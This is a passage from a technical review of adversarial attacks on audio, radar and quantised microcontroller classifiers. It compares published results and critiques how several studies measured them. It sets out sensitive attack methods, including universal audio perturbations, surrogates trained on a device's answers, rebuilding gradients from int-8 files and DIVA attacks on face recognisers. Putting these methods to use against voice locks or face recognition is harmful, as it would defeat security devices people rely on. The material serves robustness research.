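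An attacker can change a sound recording's waveform, a list of air-pressure samples, or the spectrogram that the software computes from it. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) reports FGSM and 10-step PGD attacks on waveforms with ε = 0.01. The first three columns of figures below show accuracy when any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. The last column shows how often PGD produced one particular wrong answer.

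| Task | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Targeted PGD success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken commands, 35 words | 98.37% | 91.12% | 54.35% | 12.63% |
| City noises, 10 classes | 86.22% | 48.50% | 43.06% | 30.21% |
| Recording locations, 10 classes | 76.65% | 13.31% | 6.59% | 77.27% |
| Speaker verification | 99.66% | 90.68% | 0.38% | 12.43% |

FGSM hardly affects the speech networks. PGD defeats speaker verification almost completely, but the command recogniser is still right more than half the time, and PGD rarely changes a command into one the attacker chose. That targeted result, 12.63%, is more relevant to the voice-controlled lock from the previous section, because only "open" moves the bolt.

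These figures probably understate what PGD can do, because Bhattacharya and colleagues set the step size to 0.01, the same as epsilon. A sample that starts from its original value can then only be at the upper limit, at the lower limit or back where it began. In the earlier example with two inputs, the best value for u was 0.25, halfway to the limit, and steps of this size would have missed it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, another iterative method, brought the command recogniser down to 22.40%, but it has no fixed epsilon, so some of its advantage may come from larger changes.

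Time is a greater obstacle for an attacker who wants to alter live speech. PGD took about 2.5 seconds to process a one-second command on a workstation graphics card, so the command was over before the perturbation was ready. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a separate network to generate perturbations in a single pass. It took 6.7 milliseconds per command and cut the recogniser's accuracy to 3.42%. The network limits the size of the change in a compressed representation of the sound, not in the waveform, so its perturbations may be larger than PGD's.

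Another way to save time is to compute a single perturbation in advance that works on many recordings. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated such universal perturbations for image classifiers, and the same calculation applies to audio. The attacker collects N recordings and looks for one δ, within the usual limit, that maximises the average loss:

(1/N)·[L(x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + L(x_N + δ, y_N)]

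PGD can produce a universal perturbation, one that works across many recordings, if it averages the gradients of all the recordings in the attacker's collection before each step. Where the gradients for a sample have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a universal perturbation usually has to be larger than one made for a single recording. It must also work on recordings outside the collection, which only a test on new recordings can establish.

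Timing is an added problem with sound, because the attacker doesn't know exactly when a person will start to speak. A perturbation that lines up with the word in a file may arrive a tenth of a second late in a room. When computing δ, the attacker can shift it by a random amount for each recording so that it doesn't depend on exact alignment. The resulting universal perturbation is a short sound that the attacker can play on a loop, without listening or computing anything during the attack.

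### From a spectrogram back to sound

In an older keyword-spotting test, Pintor and colleagues trained a network to recognise four words ("up", "down", "left" and "right"), and it got 99% of the test recordings right. They then ran PGD on the spectrograms for 200 steps of size 5, with an L2 limit of ε = 50, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

That result alone does not show whether any sound has the altered spectrogram. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is in each short stretch of time, but discards the phase, which describes how the waves line up. Successive stretches also overlap, so the same sample contributes to several columns. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, with a 512-sample window that moves forward 128 samples at a time, gives a spectrogram with roughly 125 columns of 257 values, or about 32,000 numbers. Only 16,000 samples determine all of these numbers,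 so most arbitrary changes to the spectrogram produce one that no sound has.

Pintor and colleagues converted the altered spectrograms back to waveforms with the Griffin-Lim method. This method starts with estimated phases in place of the missing ones, converts the result to sound and back to a spectrogram, restores the desired strengths, and repeats until the waveform's spectrogram is close to the altered one. The researchers then computed new spectrograms from these waveforms and ran the network again, and the attack still worked. They report that a person could still recognise the words easily.

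The test uses only four words, and an attack counts as a success if the network merely confuses "up" and "left". The check is still useful because it takes little effort and rules out the possibility that the network failed only on impossible pictures. It doesn't involve a loudspeaker or a microphone, whereas wake-word attacks played aloud in a room must work through both.

Many microcontrollers use a more compact input, which gives an attacker much more freedom to find a sound that changes the input as intended. The keyword spotter described at the beginning of the report reduces one second of sound to 490 numbers, so many different waveforms produce the same numbers. The sound the attacker finds may still be loud.

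### Radar recordings of people

The earliest of these attacks on radio sensing targeted a small Doppler system with four outputs: walking, lying on a bed, turning over and no signs of a person. According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), the first tests on this system used FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. Other researchers later ran FGSM and PGD on a network that recognises activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals.

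Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) worked with a low-power radar for smart homes in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*. The data were 2,347 recordings of nine people performing six hand gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up. Each recording became a sequence of 50 range-Doppler maps of 80 by 126 values, or 504,000 values per recording.

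They trained three types of network on some of the people and tested them on others. A small convolutional network of under 3 MB, meant for cheap household hardware, got 74% of the test gestures right. A larger ResNeXt network got 72%, and a third network, which adds a memory of earlier frames, got 67%. These accuracies, measured before any attack, are modest and suggest that the networks didn't generalise well to new people.

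Every attack aimed at a chosen wrong gesture and had one second of computing time. With full knowledge of the network, the basic iterative method always succeeded. The median change was no more than about one grey level out of 255. With less knowledge, the attacker had to use a surrogate model, and success fell steeply, as the first two columns of figures show:

| What the attacker's surrogate shares with the target | All frames, small surrogate | All frames, ResNeXt surrogate | Padding only, small surrogate | Padding only, ResNeXt surrogate |
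| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (white-box) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 74% |
| Same design, different training people | 79% | 35% | 68% | 51% |
| Same training recordings, different design | 35% | 28% | 48% | 28% |
| Different design and training people | 30% | 19% | 41% | 25% |

The first row applies to an attacker who buys an identical radar and reads out its network, while an attacker who knows only the kind of product and collects their own gestures is closer to the last. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the time limit, which allowed about 200 steps on the small network and fewer on the larger ones. That limit does not apply to an attacker who can prepare in advance.

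The right half of the table comes from a more restricted attack, in which Ozbulak and colleagues changed only the padding frames. If a gesture takes fewer than 50 frames, the software fills the rest of the sequence with a neutral frame, the median of all the recordings. The attack still produced the chosen label in 84% of white-box cases on the small network. It needed a larger total change, and it failed on long gestures such as drumming, which leave little or no padding.

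The result is alarming because the network's output can depend on frames in which nothing happens. It is less useful for attacking a device, because the software adds the padding after the radar has recorded the gesture, so no radio signal can alter it. An attacker would need to write to the processor's memory after the padding is added. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that the attacker could compute the padding once and reuse it, which would help someone who already has that access but has little time during the gesture.

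### From a radar picture back to a signal

*Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that identify the type of a radar signal from a coloured time-frequency image. The attacker transmits the signal and wants the receiver to mislabel it. A perturbed image is no use to this attacker, who has to transmit a waveform. Speech researchers face the same problem.

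The transform behind the image, the short-time Fourier transform, gives a complex number for each combination of time and frequency. The image shows only the size of that number, and the original can't be recovered from the size alone. Ma and colleagues therefore moved the attack one stage earlier:

1. Compute the transform of the signal and keep the real and imaginary parts.
2. Calculate the coloured image from them and pass it to the network.
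3. Follow the gradient back through the colouring and change the real and imaginary parts.
4. Repeat, then apply the inverse transform to obtain a waveform.

In simulation, this method fooled five networks in 80–100% of white-box cases. PGD on the image alone succeeded in 95–100% of cases and FGSM in only 5–63%, with a limit of 10 grey levels. The waveform method keeps the phase but doesn't solve the overlap problem, because the altered real and imaginary parts may also disagree between neighbouring columns. The inverse transform then returns a compromise between them, so an attacker should compute a new image from the waveform and confirm that the label is still wrong, as Pintor and colleagues did for speech. The method also sets no limit on the change to the waveform, which Ma and colleagues leave to later work.

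They tested transfer to four lightweight networks of the kind used on mobile devices and reported average success rates above 60%. Many of the individual rates are 66.67% or 67%, which is a reason for some caution. The experiment had three types of signal, and if these were equally common, a network that gave every signal the same label would be wrong exactly two-thirds of the time. The perturbation may have pushed most signals into one class, in which case it couldn't disguise a signal that already belonged to that class.

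More recent work starts from the signal itself. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attacked networks that read the radar receiver's samples directly and identify the type of jamming. A jammer sends false echoes, and the perturbation is a small addition to its own transmission. To prepare for what happens on the way to the receiver, they maximise the average loss over random distortions T:

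average over T of L(f(T(x + δ)), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Each transformation T combines a short delay, a rotation of the signal's phase and random noise. The same method, called expectation over transformation, can make a printed pattern more robust to changes in angle, or a sound more robust to changes in start time. Xing and colleagues also cut the signal into segments to make the attack rely less on the long-range patterns that one particular surrogate model had learned.

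Xing and colleagues tested 72 pairings of surrogate and target among nine networks and improved the average black-box success rate by 10.36% over the best earlier method. The false echoes kept their full strength after the receiver's filter, so the perturbation didn't weaken the jamming it was meant to disguise. The tests were all simulated. They modelled delay by rotating samples from the end of the signal to the beginning, and used random noise for all the background clutter. The perturbation survived these modelled distortions, but they didn't test it over a real radio channel.

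In two other studies, the attacker also acts through a transmission. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) uses measurements from a radar on a moving stage, with a second radar as the attacker's transmitter, and simulates attacks that hide an object or replace it with another. *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (2025) describes how small frequency variations in a transmitted signal can smear the pattern that a moving body leaves in the reflected signal. This attack suits systems that recognise activities from someone else's wireless signal, because whoever controls the transmitter can interfere without touching the sensor.

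### Whether the results are comparable

The epsilons in these experiments measure different things. In a photograph, 8/255 is about 3% of the range of each colour value. For a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, 0.01 is only 0.5% of the range, but its effect depends on the volume of the recording. A perturbation of that size is faint beside speech that peaks at 0.8, but it is a fifth as large as speech that peaks at 0.05. Pintor's limit of 50 is an L2 norm on spectrogram values, which have a much wider range than pixels. The single grey level in Ozbulak's gesture experiment is the change that the attack needed, whereas the other figures are limits that the researchers set.

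These figures therefore don't show that radar is ten times as fragile as a camera. A radar gesture recording also has 504,000 values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so the radar attacker can add up many more small changes. A fair comparison would need a common measure of how difficult an attack is, such as the transmitter power it needs or how visible the change is, and epsilon measures neither.

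Some perturbed inputs could never come from a sensor. Any colour image is a possible picture, although some small changes to it cannot come from the raw pixels, as the earlier Bayer example showed. Any waveform whose samples are within range is a possible recording, but spectrograms need the conversion and recheck described above.

Range-Doppler maps are the hardest inputs to perturb by transmitting signals to the sensor. An attacker can raise one value in the map by transmitting a false echo with the delay and frequency shift of an object at the corresponding distance and speed, but the echo will usually spill over into neighbouring values, which makes a fine pattern difficult to produce. Lowering a value requires cancelling an existing echo with a signal of the same strength and exactly opposite phase. For a millimetre-wave radar, an error of a millimetre or two in the path length can make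 the signal strengthen the echo instead. FGSM and PGD perturbations require both kinds of change at once, all over the map.

Ozbulak and colleagues rounded their perturbed maps to whole grey levels and kept them within the lowest and highest values in the dataset. This guarantees a valid image file, but they didn't test whether any arrangement of echoes could produce the map.

An attacker who can write to the processor's memory avoids these limits, so the results on stored files apply almost unchanged if the attacker targets the same network and has enough time. An attacker outside the device must also deliver the perturbation at the right moment and make it work on an input they may not know in advance.

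The perturbation may also have to keep working over time. These experiments score single images, one-second commands or complete gestures separately, but a program on a device may wait for several matching detections before it acts. An attacker who wants to keep the light off while a person walks past the camera needs to fool the classifier frame after frame as the picture changes. A 0% adversarial accuracy on separate photographs suggests that this is possible for someone who can compute a new perturbation for every frame, but it is much weaker evidence that a single perturbation would work for the whole walk.

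## Experiments on quantised networks and microcontrollers

Microcontrollers usually store their networks as 8-bit integers (int-8), while most of the experiments described so far used float-32 networks. Rounding removes the exact gradients that FGSM and PGD rely on, and it can erase a very small change to the input. Either effect could make an int-8 network harder to fool. Two studies of small vision networks tested this, and their results differ on how easily a perturbation transfers to an int-8 network.

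### Attacks aimed directly at the integer network

Costa and Pinto used three networks small enough for a microcontroller. One sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, one detects people in images of 96 by 96 pixels, and one distinguishes four coffee plant diseases. They trained each network in float-32 and then converted it to int-16 and int-8 under the rules of TF Lite Micro, Google's software for running networks on microcontrollers. The conversion lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. All the attacks changed stored images, so no camera was involved.

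They chose ten attacks. Six are white-box and need gradients, so Costa and Pinto ran them only on the float-32 networks and passed the resulting images to the integer versions. The other four work by sending queries, so they could attack each version directly. Costa and Pinto aimed to set each attack strong enough to push the float-32 network below random guessing, although a few never got that far, and then kept the same settings for the integers. The direct attacks on the CIFAR-10 network left these adversarial accuracies:

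| Attack | What the attacker sees | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square-L∞ | Scores | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square-L2 | Scores | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% |
| Boundary | Label only | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Label only | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% |

The int-8 network looks very robust in the first two rows but has almost no resistance in the last two. This seems odd at first, because an attacker who sees the scores has more information than one who sees only the label.

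ZOO fails because of how it estimates slopes. To estimate the slope for one pixel value, it raises and lowers that value by a small amount h and divides the difference in the scores by 2h. If h is less than half a quantisation step, both versions of the image round to the same integers, so the scores are identical and the estimated slope is zero. On the int-8 CIFAR-10 network, ZOO didn't change a single pixel on average, so the 87.5% is the network's accuracy on the original images.

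The Square attack adds random squares of colour to the image, without estimating slopes, and keeps each square that raises the network's error. It probably struggles on the int-8 network because the output is coarse. In Google's specification, class scores move in steps of 1/256, so the highest possible score is about 0.996. A square that lowers the correct class's score from 0.9990 to 0.9985 slightly raises the error on the float-32 network, but on the int-8 network both scores become 0.996 and the attacker discards the square. Boundary and GeoDA only need to know where the predicted label changes, which happens in every number format.

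Costa and Pinto also measured gradient masking directly, by estimating the gradients of the three CIFAR-10 versions with the same finite-difference method and counting the zeros. On average, zeros made up 70.20% of the gradient for float-32, 72.68% for int-16 and 88.18% for int-8. An attacker therefore gets a usable slope for about 915 of the 3,072 input values on the float-32 network and about 363 on the int-8 network. Int-8 storage clearly makes the estimates worse, but the float-32 share is also high, so most of the zeros have some other cause, such as slopes too small for the method to register.

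The label-only attacks succeeded on the int-8 networks but needed larger perturbations. The Boundary attack's average perturbation on CIFAR-10 had an L2 norm of 0.19 on the float-32 network and 1.38 on the int-8 network. On the coffee network the figures were 7.15 and 25.56. Costa and Pinto conclude that images lie further from the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) when the precision is lower. The larger perturbations could also mean that the attack searched less effectively, because attacks of this type may not find the closest adversarial example.

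In Costa and Pinto's person-detection tests, the Boundary and GeoDA attacks left the int-8 detector's accuracy unchanged at 91.0%. Quantisation can't be the reason, because the float-32 detector also stayed at its original 91.3%. Costa and Pinto say that the two attacks failed to produce any adversarial examples for this network.

### Perturbations from the float-32 version

The direct Square-L∞ attack left the int-8 CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy. When Costa and Pinto ran the same attack on the float-32 network and tested the resulting images on the int-8 version, accuracy fell to 29.9%. In the same comparison, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 67.7% for the person detector and from 78.7% to 59.9% for the coffee network. The direct attack had missed adversarial examples within the same perturbation limit, so a developer who tested only the finished int-8 file would have greatly overestimated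 its accuracy under attack.

Other attacks transferred much worse. The table below shows selected results for CIFAR-10. Its average change per input value is calculated from the L1 distances (the sum of all the absolute changes) that Costa and Pinto report. One step is 1/255 of the brightness range.

| Attack on the float-32 network | Average change, in steps | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
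| EAD | 0.2 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Square-L∞ | 2.8 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| GeoDA | 3.1 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

Part of the pattern comes from rounding at the input. If the int-8 network's input step is 1/255, rounding removes any change of less than half a step, and EAD and DeepFool changed most values by less than that. A change of 0.8 of a step rounds up to a whole step. In this way, as Costa and Pinto put it, quantisation removes small perturbations and amplifies larger ones.

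Rounding at the input can't account for the int-16 column, because int-16 steps are about 256 times finer than int-8 steps. DeepFool's images still fooled the int-16 network far less often than the float-32 network. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so its images land just past the float-32 network's boundary. Converting the weights moves that boundary slightly, which puts many of the images back on the correct side. GeoDA also searches for the boundary, and Square stops at its first success, which fits the weak transfer of both attacks even though they change the images more. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, which are designed to raise the loss as far as the limit allows. Its images probably end up well past the boundary, where a small shift doesn't change the label.

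Int-8 storage gave the three networks no useful protection against AutoAttack or the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the int-8 person detector to 2.2% and that of the coffee network to 9.5%, and Carlini-Wagner reduced both to 3.3%. In AutoAttack's images for the person detector, the largest change to any pixel value averaged little more than one brightness level, which nobody would see.

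The transferred Carlini-Wagner images fooled the int-8 CIFAR-10 network nearly every time. Their perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.26, and rounding to whole steps can add at most about 0.11 to that. Most images therefore have an adversarial example much closer than the 1.38 that the Boundary attack found. Int-8 networks may still have somewhat more distant decision boundaries than float-32 networks, but the sevenfold difference is mainly due to the Boundary attack's poor search.

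An attacker needs the float-32 network, or a close approximation, for all of this. The original may be public, as many small vision models are. An attacker who has read the int-8 file from a device can also convert its integers back to floating point, compute the attack on the resulting network and round the images at the end. Costa and Pinto count this as a transfer attack and say that white-box attacks can't be applied directly to quantised networks, but the distinction matters little to an attacker who already has the file.

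### A surrogate trained on the device's own answers

An attacker who can't read the file has to build a substitute for it. Huckelberry and colleagues assume that the attacker has temporary physical access to the device, bypasses the camera and attaches a second microcontroller that imitates it. The second microcontroller sends in images and reads the resulting labels from the output pins. This is an attack on the link to the processor (entry point C). On the boards in this study, data goes straight from the camera connection into the network's input buffer, so no image signal processor alters the attacker's pixels.

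They labelled 50,000 images in this way for each of two targets, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a person detector. The surrogates were much larger than the targets. Huckelberry and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet that already had training on ImageNet, and trained them for ten more passes on the labelled images. They then ran FGSM and PGD on the surrogates with ε = 8/255 for 1,000 test images and tried the results on the targets:

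| Target | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, int-8 | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, float-32 | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, int-8 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection, float-32 | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The attacker reduced the int-8 CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to below 40% without seeing the target's weights, scores or gradients. The person detector lost only 12.7 points to FGSM and 10.4 to PGD. An ordinary PGD attack is almost always stronger than FGSM on the network whose gradients it uses, but its extra steps can exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

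Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the person detector was more robust because two classes have a single, simpler boundary between them, so the attacker has to change an image more to cross it. However, Costa and Pinto defeated a person detector for the same dataset almost completely, using transferred images with smaller changes. The surrogates are a more likely explanation. They agreed with the int-8 detector on 79–82% of images, but random guessing already gives 50% agreement with two labels, compared with 10% with ten. Each label also gives the attacker less information when there are only two. The surrogates reached only 70–72% accuracy at finding people, while the target reached 85.6%.

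The querying is quick enough to do on a bench, though the time depends on the board. Huckelberry and colleagues measured the average time of 1,000 queries on three STMicroelectronics boards and multiplied it by the number of queries each attack needs:

| Board | CIFAR-10, surrogate | CIFAR-10, Square-L∞ | Person detection, surrogate | Person detection, Square-L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 67.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 43.9 hours |
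| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 35.3 hours | 1.2 hours | 23.6 hours |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 0.5 hours | 9.3 hours |

The fastest board takes the same time for both tasks because its intended camera delivers at most 30 frames per second. At that rate, 9.3 hours allows about one million queries, or 1,000 for each of the 1,000 test images. The surrogate needs 50,000 queries, so it saves queries only when an attacker targets more than about 50 images. Square-L∞ would take about four minutes to attack one photograph on the slowest board, but it requires the device to reveal its scores, which few products do, and it mostly fails on int-8 networks.

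Once the attacker has the surrogate, they can also compute every further perturbation without access to the device, an advantage the table leaves out. Huckelberry and colleagues point to reusable physical perturbations, such as a sticker on a number plate or a pattern on clothing, as the likely use, but they didn't make or test any.

### Is the weakness specific to quantised hardware?

The results reported by Huckelberry and colleagues don't support their claim that their attack exploits vulnerabilities specific to quantised hardware. PGD cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier by 47.3 points on int-8 and 44.6 on float-32, while FGSM cut it by 35.3 and 33.7 points. On person detection, FGSM did slightly more damage to the int-8 network and PGD slightly more to the float-32 network. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so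 none of these differences is strong evidence that quantisation matters. Huckelberry and colleagues also note that the int-8 and float-32 curves largely overlap.

The claim rests on a comparison with other attacks. The surrogate attack performs about the same on the float-32 and int-8 versions of the CIFAR-10 network, so it exploits a weakness that both versions share. Square-L∞ cuts accuracy by 82.2 points on the float-32 version but by only 5.2 on the int-8 version. The surrogate attack therefore looks weak beside Square-L∞ on float-32 and strong on int-8 because Square-L∞ becomes much less effective.

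The comparison is uneven even if it is used only to rank the attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for the rival attacks from Costa and Pinto, whose Square-L∞ perturbations changed each value by about 0.01, a third of the 0.03 that Huckelberry and colleagues allowed. The networks have the same designs but different accuracies before the attack, so they aren't the same trained models. The label-only Boundary attack still did far more damage to the int-8 CIFAR-10 network than the surrogate attack did, although Boundary needs thousands of queries per image.

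The claim does hold in the narrower sense that judging an int-8 network by attacks that rely on small differences in its scores will overestimate its robustness. Attacks computed on a surrogate model avoid this problem because the surrogate's gradients are intact.

### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

Costa and Pinto report that perturbations from float-32 networks generally transfer poorly to integer networks. Huckelberry and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred equally well to both formats, which they say contradicts the earlier result. Differences between the two experimental set-ups explain most of the contradiction.

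One difference between the two studies is the baseline. Costa and Pinto computed each perturbation on the float-32 network and compared its effect there with its effect on the int-8 copy. An attack nearly always works best on the model it was computed on, so it was bound to lose some effect on the copy. In the other study, the perturbations came from a separate surrogate, so neither the float-32 nor the int-8 network had been used to compute them. That comparison tests whether quantisation to integers makes transfer between two different networks any harder, and it did not.

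The attacks also differ in how much they change the input. DeepFool, EAD and GeoDA look for small changes and stop near the decision boundary, while FGSM moves every pixel by the full epsilon and PGD can use most of it. Input rounding does little against changes as large as 8/255, and Costa and Pinto's PGD curves are consistent with this. On the CIFAR-10 and coffee networks, int-8 accuracy stayed high while the distortion was small, then fell in steps past a threshold. For the person detector, the three formats behaved much more alike.

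A better source model helps the attacker. Costa and Pinto's attacker has the exact float-32 network from which the int-8 version was made. With it, the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack reduced the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.6% using changes of about 0.01 per value. The attacker with a query-trained surrogate needed changes of 0.03 to reduce accuracy to 38.0%. The attacks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a manufacturer helps attackers considerably by publishing the float-32 original.

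Larger networks show the same dependence on epsilon. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether perturbations transfer between ImageNet classifiers at 32, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits. The attack was PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, at ε = 16/255. Perturbations from a 32-bit ResNet-18 fooled its 8-bit version in 99.0% of cases and its 2-bit version in 85.4%. At that epsilon, 8-bit storage gave almost no protection, and 2-bit storage protected only about one image in seven.

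### Gradients that barely agree

The gradients are a second puzzle. Costa and Pinto converted their integer networks back to floating point and compared the gradients with those of the float-32 originals. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.99 for the coffee network but 0.00 for the other two, in both int-16 and int-8. They take the zero similarity as a reason for poor transfer.

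The zero cosines between gradients are hard to believe, because an int-16 network differs from its float-32 original only by tiny rounding errors, and the PGD curves of the two coincided for CIFAR-10. If the gradients were at right angles, a small step along one network's gradient would leave the other's loss unchanged, to a first approximation. Some of the gradients may have been zero, for example because the network was extremely confident. The cosine is then undefined, and software often returns 0. Whatever the cause, this measurement is weak evidence that quantisation changes the direction of gradients.

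Yang and colleagues also found low similarities, averaging 0.118 between a 32-bit ResNet-34 and target networks of various designs and bit-widths. Even a similarity this low is plenty for an attacker when the input has many values.

The linear person detector from the section on FGSM shows why. It has 27,648 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and a perfect FGSM step with ε = 8/255 shifts its score by 8.7. Suppose a surrogate gets the sign right for 56% of the weights. The correct changes then outweigh the wrong ones by 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 of the total, which is also the cosine similarity, so the score shifts by 0.12 × 8.7, or about 1.0. That is about twenty times the shift of 0.05 that random noise of the same size typically causes.

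This attacker would need about eight times the epsilon to match the full white-box shift. On an undefended network, that is often still within the usual test limit of eight brightness levels. AutoAttack, for example, defeated Costa and Pinto's networks with changes of around one level. Real networks aren't linear, so the factor of eight is only a rough guide, but it explains how attacks can transfer between networks whose gradients have little in common. It also explains why epsilon matters so much, since an attack with a poor surrogate may fail at 1/255 and succeed at 8/255.

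### Surrogates built for integer targets

Yang and colleagues wanted a surrogate whose perturbations would fool networks of unknown design and bit-width. They found that a very coarsely quantised surrogate sometimes did better than a full-precision one when the target had a different design. Perturbations from a 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled an 8-bit ResNet-18 in 88.3% of cases, and those from a 2-bit ResNet-34 did so in 92.4%. But when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the target an 8-bit ResNet-34, the coarse surrogate did about one percentage point worse.

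Their method, quantization aware attack, combines the two extremes in one network:

1. Take a surrogate whose weights have 2 bits.
2. Train it for one more pass through the data, and alternate between rounding the activations (the values passed from layer to layer) and leaving them at full precision.
3. Run PGD or a similar attack on this surrogate, and switch between rounded and full-precision activations at every step.

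A perturbation that depends on one level of rounding gains nothing in half of the steps, so the attack tends to find changes that work with and without rounding. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and ten steps, Yang and colleagues used a small ResNet-20 as the surrogate to attack five 8-bit networks of different designs. Ordinary PGD fooled them in 36–75% of cases, averaging about 60%. With the modified surrogate, the range was 53–93% and the average about 80%.

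To see what had changed inside the target, they measured how far a perturbation moves the output of each layer k:

‖f_k(x_adv) − f_k(x)‖₂ / ‖f_k(x)‖₂

This ratio shrinks if rounding inside the network erases the effect of a perturbation. For targets of 2 to 5 bits, perturbations from an ordinary 32-bit surrogate changed the layers' outputs much less than a white-box attack on the target did. Perturbations from the modified surrogate lost less of their effect.

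The similarity of the gradients rose only from 0.118 to 0.125, but the momentum attack's average success rate on seven undefended, full-precision ImageNet networks rose from 58.2% to 79.1%. Making perturbations survive changes in precision evidently helps them transfer in general, and gradient similarity at a single image is a poor predictor of the attack's success.

An unusual bit-width therefore does not protect a device if the attacker prepares for it. The attack needs no queries to the device, only a surrogate trained on suitable images, and one extra pass of training takes little compute. The study covers standard image sets, for which training data is easy to get. An attacker targeting a sensor whose data is private would first have to collect some.

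### Fooling the device and not the original

A company that ships an int-8 network usually keeps the float-32 original on its servers and uses it to check suspicious inputs, but the two sometimes disagree even on ordinary images. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) compared three ImageNet classifiers with their int-8 copies. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, but one version was right and the other wrong on 6.3–8.1% of the images.

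Their attack, DIVA, searches for more such disagreements. If p_orig(y) is the probability that the original gives to the correct label y, and p_dev(y) is the probability from the copy on the device, the attacker maximises

p_orig(y) − c·p_dev(y)

within the usual limit. The first term rewards images that the original still classifies correctly, and the second rewards images that the device gets wrong. The constant c sets the balance between them, and Hao and colleagues mostly used c = 1. They ran 20 steps of PGD with this formula in place of the loss, with a step size of one brightness level and ε = 8/255. In one of their examples, the original still recognised a pineapple with 76.1% confidence while the int-8 copy saw a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79.2%.

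An attack counted as a success only if it fooled the int-8 copy and left the original's answer correct. The results depend on what the attacker has:

| Attack | What the attacker has | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD on the copy | The int-8 copy | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA, white-box | The copy and the original | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA with a rebuilt original | The int-8 copy only | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA, black-box | Neither network's weights | 30.3–77.2% |

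The third row is the most relevant to an edge device, because the attacker can buy the device but can't get into the company's servers. Hao and colleagues took the copy's weights, scales and zero-points, built a float-32 network of the same design and trained it on 12,811 images to imitate the copy. This network resembled the original closely enough to predict which images the original would still classify correctly.

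DIVA, which is designed to fool the int-8 copy but not the original, fooled the copy in 95.1–97.0% of cases. This is only slightly below the 98.4–98.7% for PGD, which does not take the original into account. On ResNet50, PGD fooled the copy in 98.7% of cases but fooled only the copy in about 41%, so well over half of its images also fooled the original. Someone who extracts the network from a device can therefore use it to attack the larger version in the cloud.

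Hao and colleagues also used DIVA to attack a face recogniser for 150 people. They computed the perturbations on a training-time simulation of the quantised network, which supplies approximate gradients through the straight-through estimator, and then converted that network to an int-8 file for a 64-bit Arm processor of the type found in phones. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases. A targeted version gave the attacker some control over the mistake. In tests on ten people, it narrowed the wrong answers to about 8 of the 150 people on average, which is still too imprecise to unlock a door as a particular employee.

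This test bears on the claim that white-box attacks don't work on integer networks. Google's software doesn't provide gradients for an int-8 file, but Hao and colleagues say that an attacker can use the scales, zero-points and weights in the file to rebuild a differentiable version without losing accuracy. The missing gradients are therefore little more than an inconvenience for an attacker who has the file. All three ImageNet designs in the test are larger than the networks on most microcontrollers, so the exact success rates may not carry over to the smallest devices.

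Adversarial training sharply reduced the attacks' success rate. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD fooled the quantised copy but not the original in 10.5% of cases, and DIVA with c = 5 did so in 12.8%. But the quantised copy still classified only about 22% of the attacked images correctly. The success rates seem to be low partly because the attacks often fooled both versions, which makes an attack easier to detect but doesn't prevent it.

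A manufacturer can guard against DIVA by replaying suspicious inputs on the exact file that the device runs. This is easy for a single product with one firmware version, but Hao and colleagues point out that large companies may have thousands of slightly different copies in use. They cite Facebook's estimate that its models run on more than 2,000 kinds of chip. The company would also need the input itself, which it can't recover if the device doesn't store images.

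### When the device holds only the first layers

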